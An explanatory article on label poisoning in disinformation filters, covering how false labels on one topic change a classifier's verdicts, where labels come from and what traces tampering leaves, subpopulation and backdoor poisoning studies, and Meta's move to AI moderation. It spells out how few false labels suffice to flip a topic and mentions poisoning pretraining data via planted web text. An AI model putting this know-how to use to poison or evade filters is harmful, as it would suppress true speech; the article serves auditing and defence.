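# Label poisoning in disinformation filters and how audits can detect it

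## How a disinformation filter is trained and where its labels come from

A disinformation filter is a program that scores social media posts for disinformation, which is false information spread to deceive. A platform uses the scores to decide which posts to flag, demote or remove. The filter is a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, and it learns from posts already judged "factual" or "disinformation". That judgement is the post's label. The organisation that trains and runs the filter, its operator, gathers labels from many label sources, including paid annotators, fact-checkers, ratings of news sites, user reports and other AI models.

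During training, the filter sees only a post's text and its label, not the facts behind the post, so anyone who can change the labels can change the filter. Label poisoning means deliberately supplying false labels, against the operator's stated rules, to change what the filter learns. In politics, the worrying case is when the false labels concentrate on a single subject, the targeted topic. The filter then flags true posts about that subject while still scoring well overall. To detect this, an auditor needs to know how labels affect the filter's verdicts, who was in a position to alter them, and what evidence an alteration leaves.

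### From labelled posts to a verdict

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology taxonomy of attacks on AI, divides the life of a classifier into training and deployment. Disinformation filters are trained by supervised learning, in which the operator gives labelled examples to a training algorithm. The algorithm adjusts the model to minimise the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. Once deployed, the model scores new posts that have no label.

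Before any of this the text has to become numbers. In the simplest design each number records whether a certain phrase occurs in the post (1 if it does, 0 if it does not), and each phrase has a weight. The filter adds up the weights of the phrases it finds, plus a fixed starting value, to get a total z. It then converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

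A toy filter has weights for three phrases, 1.8 for "miracle cure", 0.9 for "leaked" and −1.1 for "county clerk", and a starting value of −1.0. A post containing "leaked" and "miracle cure" gets z = 1.7 and a score of 0.85. A post containing "leaked" and "county clerk" gets z = −1.2 and a score of 0.23.

Training sets the weights. A common loss is −ln(score) when the label is "disinformation" and −ln(1 − score) when the label is "factual". A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the label agrees with it and 2.30 if the label contradicts it. To reduce the loss, the algorithm subtracts the label (1 for "disinformation", 0 for "factual") from the score and moves the starting value and the weight of every phrase in the post a small step in the opposite direction, whether or not the label is true. Suppose an annotator labels the county clerk post "factual". The difference is 0.23, and with a step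 size of 0.5 the two weights and the starting value each fall by about 0.12, which lowers the post's score to 0.18. If the annotator had chosen "disinformation", the difference would have been −0.77 and the same three numbers would have risen by about 0.38 each.

Most current filters replace the phrase list with a language model, which turns the whole post into hundreds or thousands of numbers reflecting its wording, subject and tone. Training involves more arithmetic but still works by comparing the score with the label and then adjusting the weights. Posts on the same subject tend to get similar numbers even when they share few words, so the labels on some of them also affect the scores of the rest.

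A score is not yet a verdict. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter flags every post that scores above it. A platform may well use several, for instance a warning label above 0.6, demotion above 0.8 and removal above 0.95. Raising a threshold spares more factual posts and lets more disinformation through. Lowering it does the reverse. The two kinds of mistake have standard names, shown here with invented counts for 1,000 posts, of which 900 are factual:

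| | Filter flags the post | Filter does not flag the post |
|---|---|---|
| Post is disinformation | True positive (80) | False negative (20) |
| Post is factual | False positive (18) | True negative (882) |

The false positive rate is the share of factual posts that the filter flags, here 18 out of 900, or 2%. The false negative rate is the share of disinformation it misses, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Operators estimate both rates on posts they kept out of training. But those test posts often get their labels from the same sources as the training posts, so false labels distort both the filter and the test.

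### Label poisoning, hidden triggers and disguised posts

Label poisoning has three conditions that matter in an audit: the label must be false, the person supplying it must intend to change the filter, and the act must break the operator's own rules. A wrong label without that intent is a labelling error, whether it comes from random slips or consistent bias. If the operator instructs annotators in writing to mark true posts on some subject as disinformation, annotators who comply are not poisoning the labels. The filter may be just as unfair, but the fault lies in the policy.

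Security researchers use "poisoning" more broadly. Vassilev and colleagues apply it to any attack at the training stage, when an attacker might control part of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. They trace the earliest cases to computer security, with attacks on worm signature generation in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008. Spam filters resemble disinformation filters, since both sort messages based on how people labeled earlier ones. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy also covers "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker plants training examples but has no control over the labels. An auditor who checks every label and finds them all correct has therefore ruled out label poisoning but not clean-label poisoning.

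In poisoning with a hidden trigger, usually called a backdoor, the attacker adds a pattern, such as an odd phrase, to some training examples and later adds the same pattern to the posts whose verdict is to change. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training and test data. A filter with a backdoor behaves normally on every post without the trigger, so an auditor who does not know the trigger can test for a long time and find nothing. Label poisoning on a topic needs no trigger, so ordinary posts by people unaware of the attack get the wrong verdict, and an auditor can collect or write such posts.

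Evasion means altering a false post, for example by rewording or misspelling it, until an already trained filter scores it as factual. It doesn't change the filter, whose training labels may be sound, and it typically produces a false negative. The poisoning discussed here produces false positives on undisguised posts.

### The label sources and the traces they leave

The provenance record largely determines what an auditor can reconstruct. It logs who set or changed a label, when, and under which instructions. Some label sources produce this record in the course of ordinary work, but others produce one only if the operator has decided to keep it.

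Labels traditionally come from paid annotators. They read posts in a labelling tool, apply written guidelines and choose a verdict, often with several people voting on the same post and a supervisor settling ties. Many work for contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms whose staff review posts for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Moderators' decisions become labels once an operator trains a filter on them. The annotator, the supervisor, whoever edits the guidelines, and any engineer with write access to the database could alter these labels. A good tool stores each vote with an annotator number, a time and the guideline version. If someone later changes the final label directly in the database, it no longer matches the votes, and an auditor can search for such mismatches. This check is impossible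 if the operator kept only the final labels.

The labour market makes these records fragile. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from Australia's RMIT University, cites a 2023 *Time* investigation which found that Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour labelling extreme content for an earlier model of ChatGPT. The newsletter also reports that Meta abruptly ended a major contract in February 2026, leaving more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators without work. Low pay encourages haste, which causes labelling errors that have nothing to do with tampering. When a contract ends, the people who could explain a strange batch of labels disperse, and the detailed logs may stay with a contractor that no longer has any duty to the operator.

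Fact-checkers' verdicts look more reliable because a named organisation publishes them with its reasoning, but they apply to claims, and a filter needs labels on posts. A person or matching software has to decide which posts make the claim, and a single verdict may be applied to thousands of them. Someone also has to convert a scale with steps such as "mostly false" or "missing context" into two labels. A label can therefore change in at least three places, which are the fact-checker's editorial office, the matching step and the conversion table. The verdict is well documented because the article is public and dated, corrections normally appear on the page, and web archives hold earlier versions. The matching and conversion happen inside the operator's systems, so an auditor who finds a sound verdict attached to a post that never made the claim should look there.

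Ratings of whole news sites are the cheapest way to get a large training set. When a rating organisation judges a site unreliable, the operator labels every article from that site, and perhaps every post linking to it, as disinformation. This method inevitably mislabels some articles, because unreliable sites also publish accurate reports and good sites publish mistakes. It also gives very few people control over many labels. If a site has 4,000 articles in the training set, changing its rating flips 4,000 labels. The rating organisation's staff could make that change, and so could whoever maintains the operator's copy of the list. An auditor can compare the operator's copy with the rating organisation's published rating for the same date. A difference suggests that the change was made on the operator's side. If the rating organisation itself changed the rating, it should have stated a reason.

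Anyone with an account can influence labels that draw on user reports. An operator might label a post as disinformation once enough people have reported it, or might use reports only to choose which posts a reviewer looks at. The second practice is safer, but organised reporting can still fill the review queue with posts on one subject. Platforms log the account, time and stated reason for each report, so a campaign may show up as a burst from new accounts or from accounts that always report together. However, sincere, angry users can produce a similar burst. Reports can now also pass through software before they are logged. Meta (2026) announced a support assistant that takes reports of problematic content and helps users follow what happens next. If an assistant rewords or sorts a complaint, an auditor needs both the user's original input and the category the assistant assigned.

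When a user appeals a decision, a reviewer looks at the post again and upholds or reverses the verdict, and the result can serve as a label. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, an article on the German technology site heise that summarizes *Financial Times* reporting, states that Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' earlier decisions in appeals. The reviewer and anyone who can reassign or reopen cases could alter these labels. Each case file should record the original decision, the appeal, the reviewer and the final decision, which makes appeals one of the better documented sources of labels.

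Labels from appeals suffer from selection bias. If only people whose posts were flagged can appeal, the labels leave out disinformation that the filter missed, as well as wrongly flagged posts that nobody appealed. If people on one political side appeal less often, perhaps because they expect to lose, fewer of the filter's mistakes about them get corrected, and the logs don't record the missing appeals.

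The last source of labels is another AI model. The operator gives a language model the posts and an instruction, and the model returns a label for each post. Whoever writes the instruction, picks the model or sets its options can change every label at once, and so can the company that supplies the model when it issues an update. If the operator saved the exact instruction, model version and settings, an auditor can run the job again and compare the output, which isn't possible with a human annotator's past work. Without those details, or after the supplier has withdrawn the old version, an auditor can't trace the labels' origin.

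### How far model-written labels stray

Labels from language models can lean heavily in one direction without any tampering. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) measured this in three openly available models, Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct, each with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Each model labelled tweets from six existing test sets covering hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Kotte repeated every task under four instructions: a plain one, one stressing safety and fairness, one describing the model as only a labelling function, and one allowing it to reason step by step before answering. None of the tasks concerns disinformation, but the hate speech and offensive language tasks are structured like disinformation filtering, with one label for harmful posts and one for harmless posts.

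On these tasks the models erred in opposite directions. With the plain instruction, Zephyr labelled 72.9% of the offensive tweets harmless and only 3.1% of the harmless ones offensive. Mistral wrongly labelled 60.4% of the non-hateful tweets as hate speech, and Qwen 53.3%. A filter trained on Mistral's labels would therefore learn from examples in which most non-hateful posts are marked as hate speech, while one trained on Zephyr's labels would learn from examples in which most offensive posts are marked harmless. If an operator changed the labelling model halfway through a project, the labels could shift suddenly in a way that might be mistaken for deliberate intervention.

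The overall share of tweets labelled hateful can be correct even when many individual labels are wrong. In the hate speech set, 215 of the 500 tweets (43%) were hateful, and Zephyr also labelled 43% as hateful. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the other 285. These were about 68 errors each way, which cancelled out. An operator who checked only the overall share would have found no fault, although more than a quarter of the labels were wrong.

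The abortion results come closest to the political case. People had marked 67.5% of those 280 tweets as opposed to abortion. Zephyr labeled 27.9% of them that way, and Mistral and Qwen 43.9% each. Many of the tweets they missed were labeled neutral. All three models understated opposition under all four instructions, though the size of the gap varied. Mistral's figure rose to 53.9% when it could reason first and fell to 37.1% under the safety wording. A large, one-sided distortion on a single political topic can therefore arise without anyone intending it, and an auditor who finds one in model-written labels can't conclude from that alone that the labels were poisoned. The models are small by the standards of late 2026 and the stance result covers one topic, so the size of the gap may not carry over to the models that platforms now use.

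A much larger experiment used stronger models, but it measured the conclusions drawn from labels rather than the accuracy of the labels themselves. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. They then used the labels to test 2,361 typical research hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The labels led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses with the strongest models of the time and about half with the smallest. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65%, in some set-ups, for classifying ideology and political framing.

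These error rates are the share of conclusions that were wrong, not the share of labels. They still bear on filters, because training a classifier also fits a statistical pattern to labels, and a modest number of errors in the wrong places can change that pattern. Baumann and colleagues found no link between the risk of a wrong conclusion and how well human annotators agreed on a task, so even a task that people find easy can lead to one. More accurate models reduced the risk without removing it.

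In the same experiment, a dishonest person could have produced a false finding for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed by choosing among the tested models and a handful of rewordings of the instruction. The same method could have hidden a real effect in 98.1% of the cases that had one, and reversed its direction in 68.3% of those cases. The wording of the instruction explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, so it makes little difference on average, but a person who tries many combinations needs only one that gives the result they want. Baumann and colleagues consider such manipulation virtually impossible to distinguish from honest work afterwards, and they recommend that researchers fix their set-up in advance and report every combination they tried. An auditor should ask an operator for the same list, since the instruction that produced the final labels can look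 reasonable on its own.

Human labels remain the best check. In the same study, using 100 human labels alone kept false findings to around 10%, compared with 30 to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. Researchers, at least, often neglect such checks. Of the 85 papers in the study's review that recommended language models for labelling, 48 disregarded validation of the model.

### When a prompted model does the moderating

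An operator can also have a language model judge each post directly instead of training a classifier. The operator writes a prompt that sets out its policy, perhaps with a few example posts and their correct verdicts, and sends it to the model with each post. There may then be no large set of labelled posts to poison, but the verdicts still depend on the policy and examples that people write, so part of the risk moves to the prompt.

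The policy text is the most exposed part. Adding one sentence about a subject can immediately change the verdict on every post about it, without retraining. In Kotte's abortion results, a general safety reminder that didn't mention abortion lowered the share of tweets Mistral counted as opposing by almost seven percentage points. Usually only a few people can edit the prompt, and it is short enough to read in full. With a version history, an auditor can compare the prompts from two dates line by line and rerun the same posts under both, which is far easier than searching a million labels. The example posts deserve the same care because their verdicts also act as labels, and a false one among ten examples can have much more influence than one among a hundred thousand.

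The model's pretraining data is much harder to inspect. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, when its developer trains it on text mostly from the web. An operator that rents a model normally has no access to that text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to estimate that text planted in public web comments could reach about 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl, the web archive that supplies most open training sets. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in one such set.

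They also trained small models on data with traces of planted text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models came to prefer the favoured name. Later training on ordinary instructions weakened the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. These experiments do not show whether planted text could shift a large model's verdicts on political posts. Such a bias would be hard for an auditor to trace because the data that caused it belongs to another company and the operator's own records will contain no sign of it.

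A prompted model can still depend on labels. Heise reports that Meta's models learned partly from reviewers' decisions, so a prompted model may carry risks from both its prompt and its labels.

### How far platforms now rely on automated review

Platforms have used classifiers for years to find spam and abuse, and people have handled much of what the software passed on. Language models are now taking over that work. Meta stated that they were beginning to outperform people in select policy areas, according to a report carried by the US radio station WYSU (2025) in May 2025. Meta was also using them to remove posts from the review queue when it was "highly confident" that the posts broke no rules. This saves reviewers time, but no person labels those posts, so a later training set drawn from reviewers' decisions will lack them.

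In March 2026 Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Meta reported that in early results the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 attempted scams a day that no team had caught before. Its other examples involved impersonation, hijacked accounts and a fake shop. None of the examples involved political posts or disinformation, where the right answer is far more open to dispute.

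By June 2026, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026), a *Fortune* article that draws on the *Financial Times*. Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories of violation by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises the same reporting, puts the halfway mark earlier, in 2025. Meta reports that the models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. Both figures are averages from the company's internal tests, so the models could still perform much worse on a particular subject.

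Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment. This standard is sensible for most purposes, but if the models also learned from reviewers' past decisions, any bias the reviewers share would be treated as correct in both training and testing. The same document states that people still write the policies, train the models and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

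Wallace reports that some Meta employees have warned that the shift is happening too fast and with too little oversight. One insider cited by The Decoder said the models still remove harmless posts or quietly reduce their reach. heise also reports a complaint that Meta lacks adequate measures of performance, and notes that Meta rejects the criticism. Meta has also told staff to stop using Google's Gemini for moderation and switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Because Kotte's three models labelled the same tweets so differently, an auditor would want to know the date of that switch and have test results from before and after it.

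Public explanations of individual mistakes have given little detail. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta's spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, then said a day later that security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Neither explanation involved a disinformation verdict, so the case is not evidence of poisoned labels. It does show that outsiders cannot rely on the operator's first explanation, a problem that also arose that month in a dispute over Brazil's election.

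The Oversight Board, the outside experts who review Meta's moderation decisions, had asked for more openness from the start. It warned in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that moderation algorithms can lean to one side of ideological divides. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the March plan's possible gains, including fewer wrongful removals, but called for regular audits based on actual performance and for Meta to publish its test results. In October, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation cited by Wallace, still found that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them.

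## What false labels on one topic do to the filter's verdicts

Suppose an operator trains a filter on 100,000 posts, 200 of which concern a disputed recount in one county. Of those 200, 180 are correctly labeled "factual" and 20 "disinformation". Suppose also that the filter is simple and scores a new post by finding the most similar training posts and taking the share labeled "disinformation". Every new post about the recount then gets a score of 20/200, or 0.10, so the filter flags none of them at a threshold of 0.5.

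Someone now adds 200 factual posts about the recount to the training set with the false label "disinformation". The score rises to 220/400, or 0.55, so the filter flags every post about the recount, true or not. The topic false positive rate, the share of factual posts about one topic that the filter flags, rises from 0 to 100%, even though the false labels make up only 0.2% of the training set.

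The filter's overall accuracy hardly changes. If posts about the recount also make up 0.2% of what users write, then in every 100,000 posts the filter used to miss 20 pieces of disinformation and now wrongly flags 180 factual posts. Accuracy falls by 0.16 percentage points, which an operator could easily put down to chance. If the same false labels reach the test set, they also hide much of the damage on the topic itself. The filter would appear to be right about 55% of posts on the recount, although it is right about only 10% of those that users write.

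The other 99,800 training posts do not affect this calculation. With ten million of them, the score would still be 0.55, although the false labels would make up only about 0.002% of the training set. The score depends on the number of false labels relative to the number of honest labels on the same topic. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a comparable result for the pretraining of language models. Those attacks used hidden triggers, in one case to make a model switch from English to German, so the result is only an analogy for false labels on a topic.

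The number of false labels needed to change a verdict also depends on the threshold. With the three thresholds from the earlier example, a platform would do nothing to a post with a score of 0.55. Just over 250 false labels would bring a warning (above 0.6), 700 would bring demotion (above 0.8) and 3,400 would bring removal (above 0.95). Damage of this kind therefore appears first in warnings, and an auditor who looks only at removed posts may miss it.

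### Why filters generalise by topic

Real filters do not look up similar posts and count labels, but training can push them towards the same average. In the phrase-list filter described earlier, the weight for "recount" settles only when the differences between score and label cancel out across all the training posts that contain the word:

sum of (score − label) = 0

The average score of those posts must therefore equal the share of them labeled "disinformation". If 220 of the 400 posts have that label, the average score is 0.55, whatever the rest of the training set contains.

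Individual posts score above or below this average because their other phrases also count. A post with "recount" and "leaked" might score 0.8, while one that quotes the county clerk stays at 0.3. The filter would therefore flag many true posts about the recount, but probably not all of them. The effect also weakens if the falsely labelled posts share another feature, such as an unusual style, because training can then link the label to that style and leave the scores of ordinary posts on the topic unchanged. Many training methods also penalise large weights, which keeps a model from relying heavily on a pattern found in only a few examples.

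A filter can learn similar rules about subjects from correctly labeled news. In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) examined news items from the Chinese platform Weibo. Of the 29 items from 2010 to 2017 that mentioned Donald Trump, 97% were real. Of the 144 in 2018, only 33% were. Over the same periods, the share of Hong Kong items that were fake fell from 73% to 27%. A detector trained on the earlier years would tend to label news about Trump real and news about Hong Kong fake, and would often be wrong about both in 2018.

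To reduce this dependence, Zhu and colleagues trained a second model alongside each detector. It received only the names of people, places and companies, so that it, rather than the detector, would learn the link between names and verdicts. The researchers discarded it before scoring new posts. The change generally helped five detectors slightly on the 2018 news. For a detector built on BERT, a language model used in many text classifiers, a combined measure of performance on real and fake news rose from 0.760 to 0.771. Some of the gain may have come from randomly deleting words, which was also part of the training. The detectors seem to have relied on names to some extent, but names were far from their only evidence.

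Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Truth over Tricks*. They rearranged 16 misinformation datasets so that the link between topic and verdict in the training posts was reversed in the test posts. Compared with training on a random set of the same size, this lowered the accuracy of a detector built on DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 12 datasets, left it unchanged on two and raised it on two. Accuracy fell from 73.9% to 47.8% on a collection of Twitter rumours and from 80.7% to 35.1% on a Chinese dataset, but only from 100% to 94.3% on news checked by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. How much a filter relies on topic thus depends heavily on its training data, probably because some datasets offer other strong clues to the verdict.

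The same study included two language models that classified posts from a prompt, without training on any of the labels. Another model rewrote the posts to add misleading cues of tone and vocabulary. With most kinds of cue, the accuracy of the five trained detectors fell from 77–80% to below 23%, while the prompted models lost at most about six percentage points. This difference is plausible, because a model that isn't trained on an operator's labels cannot learn a false rule from them. But the prompted models started at only 53.9% and 58.8%, so they had little accuracy to lose. Newer models may do much better, but they also carry the risks from prompts and pretraining data described earlier.

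### Target damage and collateral damage

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of measuring harm to one group separately from harm to everything else. Earlier research had mostly studied attacks that lowered a classifier's accuracy everywhere, changed its verdict on a few known examples, or relied on a hidden trigger. A subpopulation attack falls between the first two in scope, because it targets a whole group of similar examples, including ones that do not exist yet, and leaves the rest alone.

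Their definitions compare two filters. Let D be the honest training set and P the examples with false labels, and write A(D) for the filter that results from training on D. A rule F decides whether a post x belongs to the group, with F(x) = 1 for posts inside it and F(x) = 0 for posts outside. If y is the correct verdict, then:

target damage = Pr[A(D + P)(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1] − Pr[A(D)(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1]

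collateral damage = Pr[A(D + P)(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0] − Pr[A(D)(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0]

Target damage is the rise in the error rate inside the group, and collateral damage is the rise outside it. Jagielski and colleagues measured both on examples not used in training, to check that the effect carried over to new cases.

In the recount example, the honest filter was wrong about 10% of posts on the topic and the poisoned one about 90%, so the target damage is 80 percentage points. The collateral damage is zero. The two figures also give the change in the overall error rate:

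overall change = topic's share of posts × target damage + share of other posts × collateral damage

With a share of 0.2%, the first term is 0.002 × 80, or 0.16 points. The overall figure changes much only if the topic is large or the collateral damage is considerable.

Target damage combines both kinds of mistake. In the example, the topic false positive rate rose by 100 points, but the filter also began to catch the 20 pieces of disinformation it used to miss, which brings the target damage down to 80. The topic false positive rate on its own is therefore the better measure of whether a filter suppresses true posts. Both definitions require comparing the filter with a version trained without the false labels. Researchers can train that version because they created the false labels themselves, but an auditor usually has only the filter that the operator runs.

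### The experiment with movie reviews

Jagielski and colleagues tested the idea on photographs, income records and text. The text experiment used 50,000 movie reviews from IMDB, which a classifier had to sort as positive or negative. The researchers trained it on 12,500 reviews and gave the simulated attacker a different 12,500, so the attacker never saw the training set.

The classifier had two versions, both built from the same BERT model, which has about 110 million parameters. Training could change only the last of BERT's twelve blocks and the final layer that gives the verdict in one version, and all twelve blocks in the other. When trained without false labels, the partly trained version was right 88.9% of the time and the fully trained one 91.3%.

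The researchers used a BERT model to represent each review's wording and content as numbers, then divided the reviews into 100 groups based on those numbers. For one group at a time, they added mislabeled reviews to the training set, equal to half, one, or two times the number of reviews in the group. The table shows the resulting target damage in percentage points.

| False examples added, compared with group size | Partly trained: worst group | Partly trained: average of worst five | Fully trained: worst group | Fully trained: average of worst five |
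|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 3.8 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Equal number | 4.9 | 2.9 | 20.4 | 12.9 |
| Twice as many | 20.3 | 6.1 | 50.6 | 30.3 |

At the highest poisoning rate, the fully trained classifier misclassified an additional half of the reviews in the worst-affected group. That group had about 129 reviews, and the attack took roughly 260 false examples, about 2% of the training set. The largest collateral damage outside the targeted group at this rate was 0.16% for the partly trained version and 0.99% for the fully trained one. An operator who checked only overall accuracy would have had little reason for concern.

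BERT resisted the false labels better than the simple learner in the recount example. An equal number of false examples flipped all of the simple learner's verdicts on the topic, but did 20 points of damage to BERT in the worst group and much less in most others. BERT had other evidence to use, because a word like "dreadful" in a film review is a strong sign of the correct label whatever group the review belongs to.

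The table also shows the most vulnerable groups, which the researchers identified from the results. They tested only a sample of the 100 groups because training took so long. Across the ten worst, the fully trained version's average damage at the highest rate was 20.6 points. These groups came from a calculation and need not match any subject a person would name. The researchers could compare both kinds of group on photographs of faces, where damage averaged 33.5 points for the five worst calculated groups and 19.2 points for the five worst groups defined by age and ethnicity. A political topic chosen for its meaning may likewise suffer less than the groups in the table.

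Accuracy for a single group can still fall considerably. On the income records, where the classifier predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, accuracy for Black women with a high school education fell from 91.4% to 76.7% at the highest poisoning rate. Automatic methods for removing poisoned examples did not reliably prevent such losses.

### A proof that some filters cannot be defended automatically

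Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, for certain kinds of learner, no automatic defence can always work. Their theorem assumes a simplified setting where the data falls into k non-overlapping groups and the learner knows which group each example belongs to. The learner gives every example in a group the same verdict, which is the most common label in that group.

For any training set of n examples from such a world, an attacker needs at most n/k false examples to reduce the probability that the learner returns its original classifier to less than one half. If k groups share n examples, the smallest group has at most n/k of them. If the attacker adds a copy of each example in that group with the opposite label, the group will contain equal numbers of both labels. Nothing in the data distinguishes the originals from the copies, so the learner can only guess which are which. If the attacker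 in the recount example had copied all 200 posts with reversed labels, the topic would have had 200 labels of each kind and a score of exactly 0.5.

A second part of the theorem gives a tighter limit when the groups differ in size. If the smallest group makes up a share s of the n examples, fewer than 2sn false examples are enough, with probability at least 1 − e^(−sn/2). For 1,000 examples in five groups, the first limit is 200 false examples. If the smallest group makes up only 1% of the data, the second limit is 20 and holds with probability above 99%.

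How much this matters in practice depends on whether real filters decide group by group. Methods that compare a post with its nearest neighbours do, and so do some linear models with more parameters than training examples. Some experiments support the conjecture that neural networks, including the language models behind most current filters, do too.

The researchers concede two limits to their theorem. A real learner may not make a single decision for a whole group, and their own experiments suggest that many do not. Some groups were hard to damage, and none fell to zero accuracy even with twice as many false examples as honest ones. The theorem also covers only purely algorithmic defences, so it does not rule out using human knowledge. The labels alone cannot show which half of a tied group is honest, but a person can find out by checking what happened in the recount.

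Jagielski and colleagues suggest a varied, carefully annotated set of test examples for this purpose. They warn that building one takes care and some knowledge of which groups an attacker might choose. For an auditor, the equivalent is a reference set, a collection of posts whose truth someone has established independently of the filter and its labels. If the set contains no posts about the recount, the auditor cannot use it to check the filter's verdicts on that topic.

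### How the size of the model and the topic change the damage

In the movie-review results, the version of the model with more freedom to change suffered more, so more adaptable models may be easier to poison. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Fragile Giants*, with 1,626 poisoning experiments on income records, photographs of celebrities and online comments. The comments came from CivilComments, a dataset in which people have labelled each comment's toxicity and themes. The researchers trained four models from the BERT family to recognise toxic comments, a task much closer to disinformation filtering than sorting movie reviews.

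The researchers reversed the labels of existing examples rather than adding new ones. Half of a group's labels were false at the moderate rate and two-thirds at the high rate. The largest model's average target damage on the comments was 27% higher than the smallest model's at the moderate rate and 45% higher at the high rate.

A simulation with artificial data suggests why. When the researchers poisoned one group, a simple model's dividing line between the two classes barely moved, because correctly labelled groups nearby held it in place. A neural network with more parameters could bend its line around the poisoned group. Applied to posts, this would mean that a small filter uses the same rule for the recount as for other elections, so correct labels on those elections outweigh the false ones. A larger filter could learn a separate rule for the recount.

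One group in the experiments consisted of 314 harmless comments associated with Buddhists. Reversing two-thirds of the labels caused 2% target damage in the smallest model, BERT Tiny, and 82% in the larger BERT Medium. Because every comment in this group was harmless, these figures are also rises in the topic false positive rate. False labels that barely affect one model can therefore badly damage another. An operator who retrains a larger model on an old training set could see harm appear even though nobody has changed the labels in years, and an auditor who looks only for recent label changes would not find the cause.

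The size of the topic also mattered. Damage averaged only 4% in the smallest groups of comments, even at higher poisoning rates, but reached 79% in one group of 5,541 comments. In the largest groups, the choice of model made little difference, about two percentage points at the high rate. Models differed most in medium-sized groups, such as the comments about Buddhists.

These results seem to contradict the theorem, in which the smallest group needs the fewest false examples, but the theorem assumes that the learner already treats each group separately. A real model has to learn to recognize the group from its examples, and may not learn a general rule from very few. The experiments also set the number of false labels in proportion to group size, so the smallest groups received very few. Size alone did not determine the damage, which differed considerably between groups of similar size. An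 auditor should hesitate to dismiss a medium-sized topic as too minor to matter, but may have less reason to worry about a topic with a few dozen training posts.

Later studies of text generators have produced conflicting results on model size. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, found that poisoning had a stronger effect on the larger of two Llama models, but *PoisonForge* (2026) found no consistent relationship across twelve models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In *PoisonForge*, ten planted examples, or 1% of the training set, produced the intended bias in 38.8% of cases on average, and the models behaved normally on other tasks. These models write text rather than sort posts, so the findings apply only loosely to filters, but they give an operator reason not to assume that a larger model will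 be safer or more vulnerable than a smaller one.

### Harmless posts flagged and abusive posts let through

A poisoned filter's mistakes depend on which labels are false. It learns to flag harmless posts if such posts are labeled "abusive", and to let abuse through if abusive posts are labeled "harmless". The CivilComments experiments showed both effects without a trigger word, the first with the group of comments about Buddhists and the second with a group of 3,111 toxic comments associated with Black people.

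In *FABLE*, a 2025 study of abusive-language filters, Liang, Cheng and colleagues inserted trigger words into non-abusive posts associated with one social group and changed the labels to "abusive". They tested the effect on 16,672 online comments, divided by race, and 6,883 tweets, divided by gender. They measured unfairness mainly by the difference between the two groups in the share of posts that the filter flagged.

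This difference grew from 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points on the comments, with a BERT variant designed to detect abusive language, and from 10.8 to 19.2 points on the tweets, with a filter trained to treat groups alike. The measure does not separate false positives from correctly flagged abuse, so it doesn't show how many more harmless posts the filters flagged.

Overall accuracy also dropped, from 75.9% to 66.0% in the first case and from 87.3% to 75.2% in the second. This was partly intended, since the researchers wanted to make the filters worse as well as less fair. In the movie-review experiment, by contrast, overall accuracy hardly changed. Liang and colleagues conclude that their method is hard to detect because of the cost of human review and the difficulty of anticipating an attack, but they did not test any detection method. An operator with a reliable test set would surely notice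 a loss of ten points, even without knowing its cause.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that poisoned training data can make a current safety classifier flag harmless requests on a particular subject, even when they contain no trigger words. The classifier's verdicts on most other subjects changed little.

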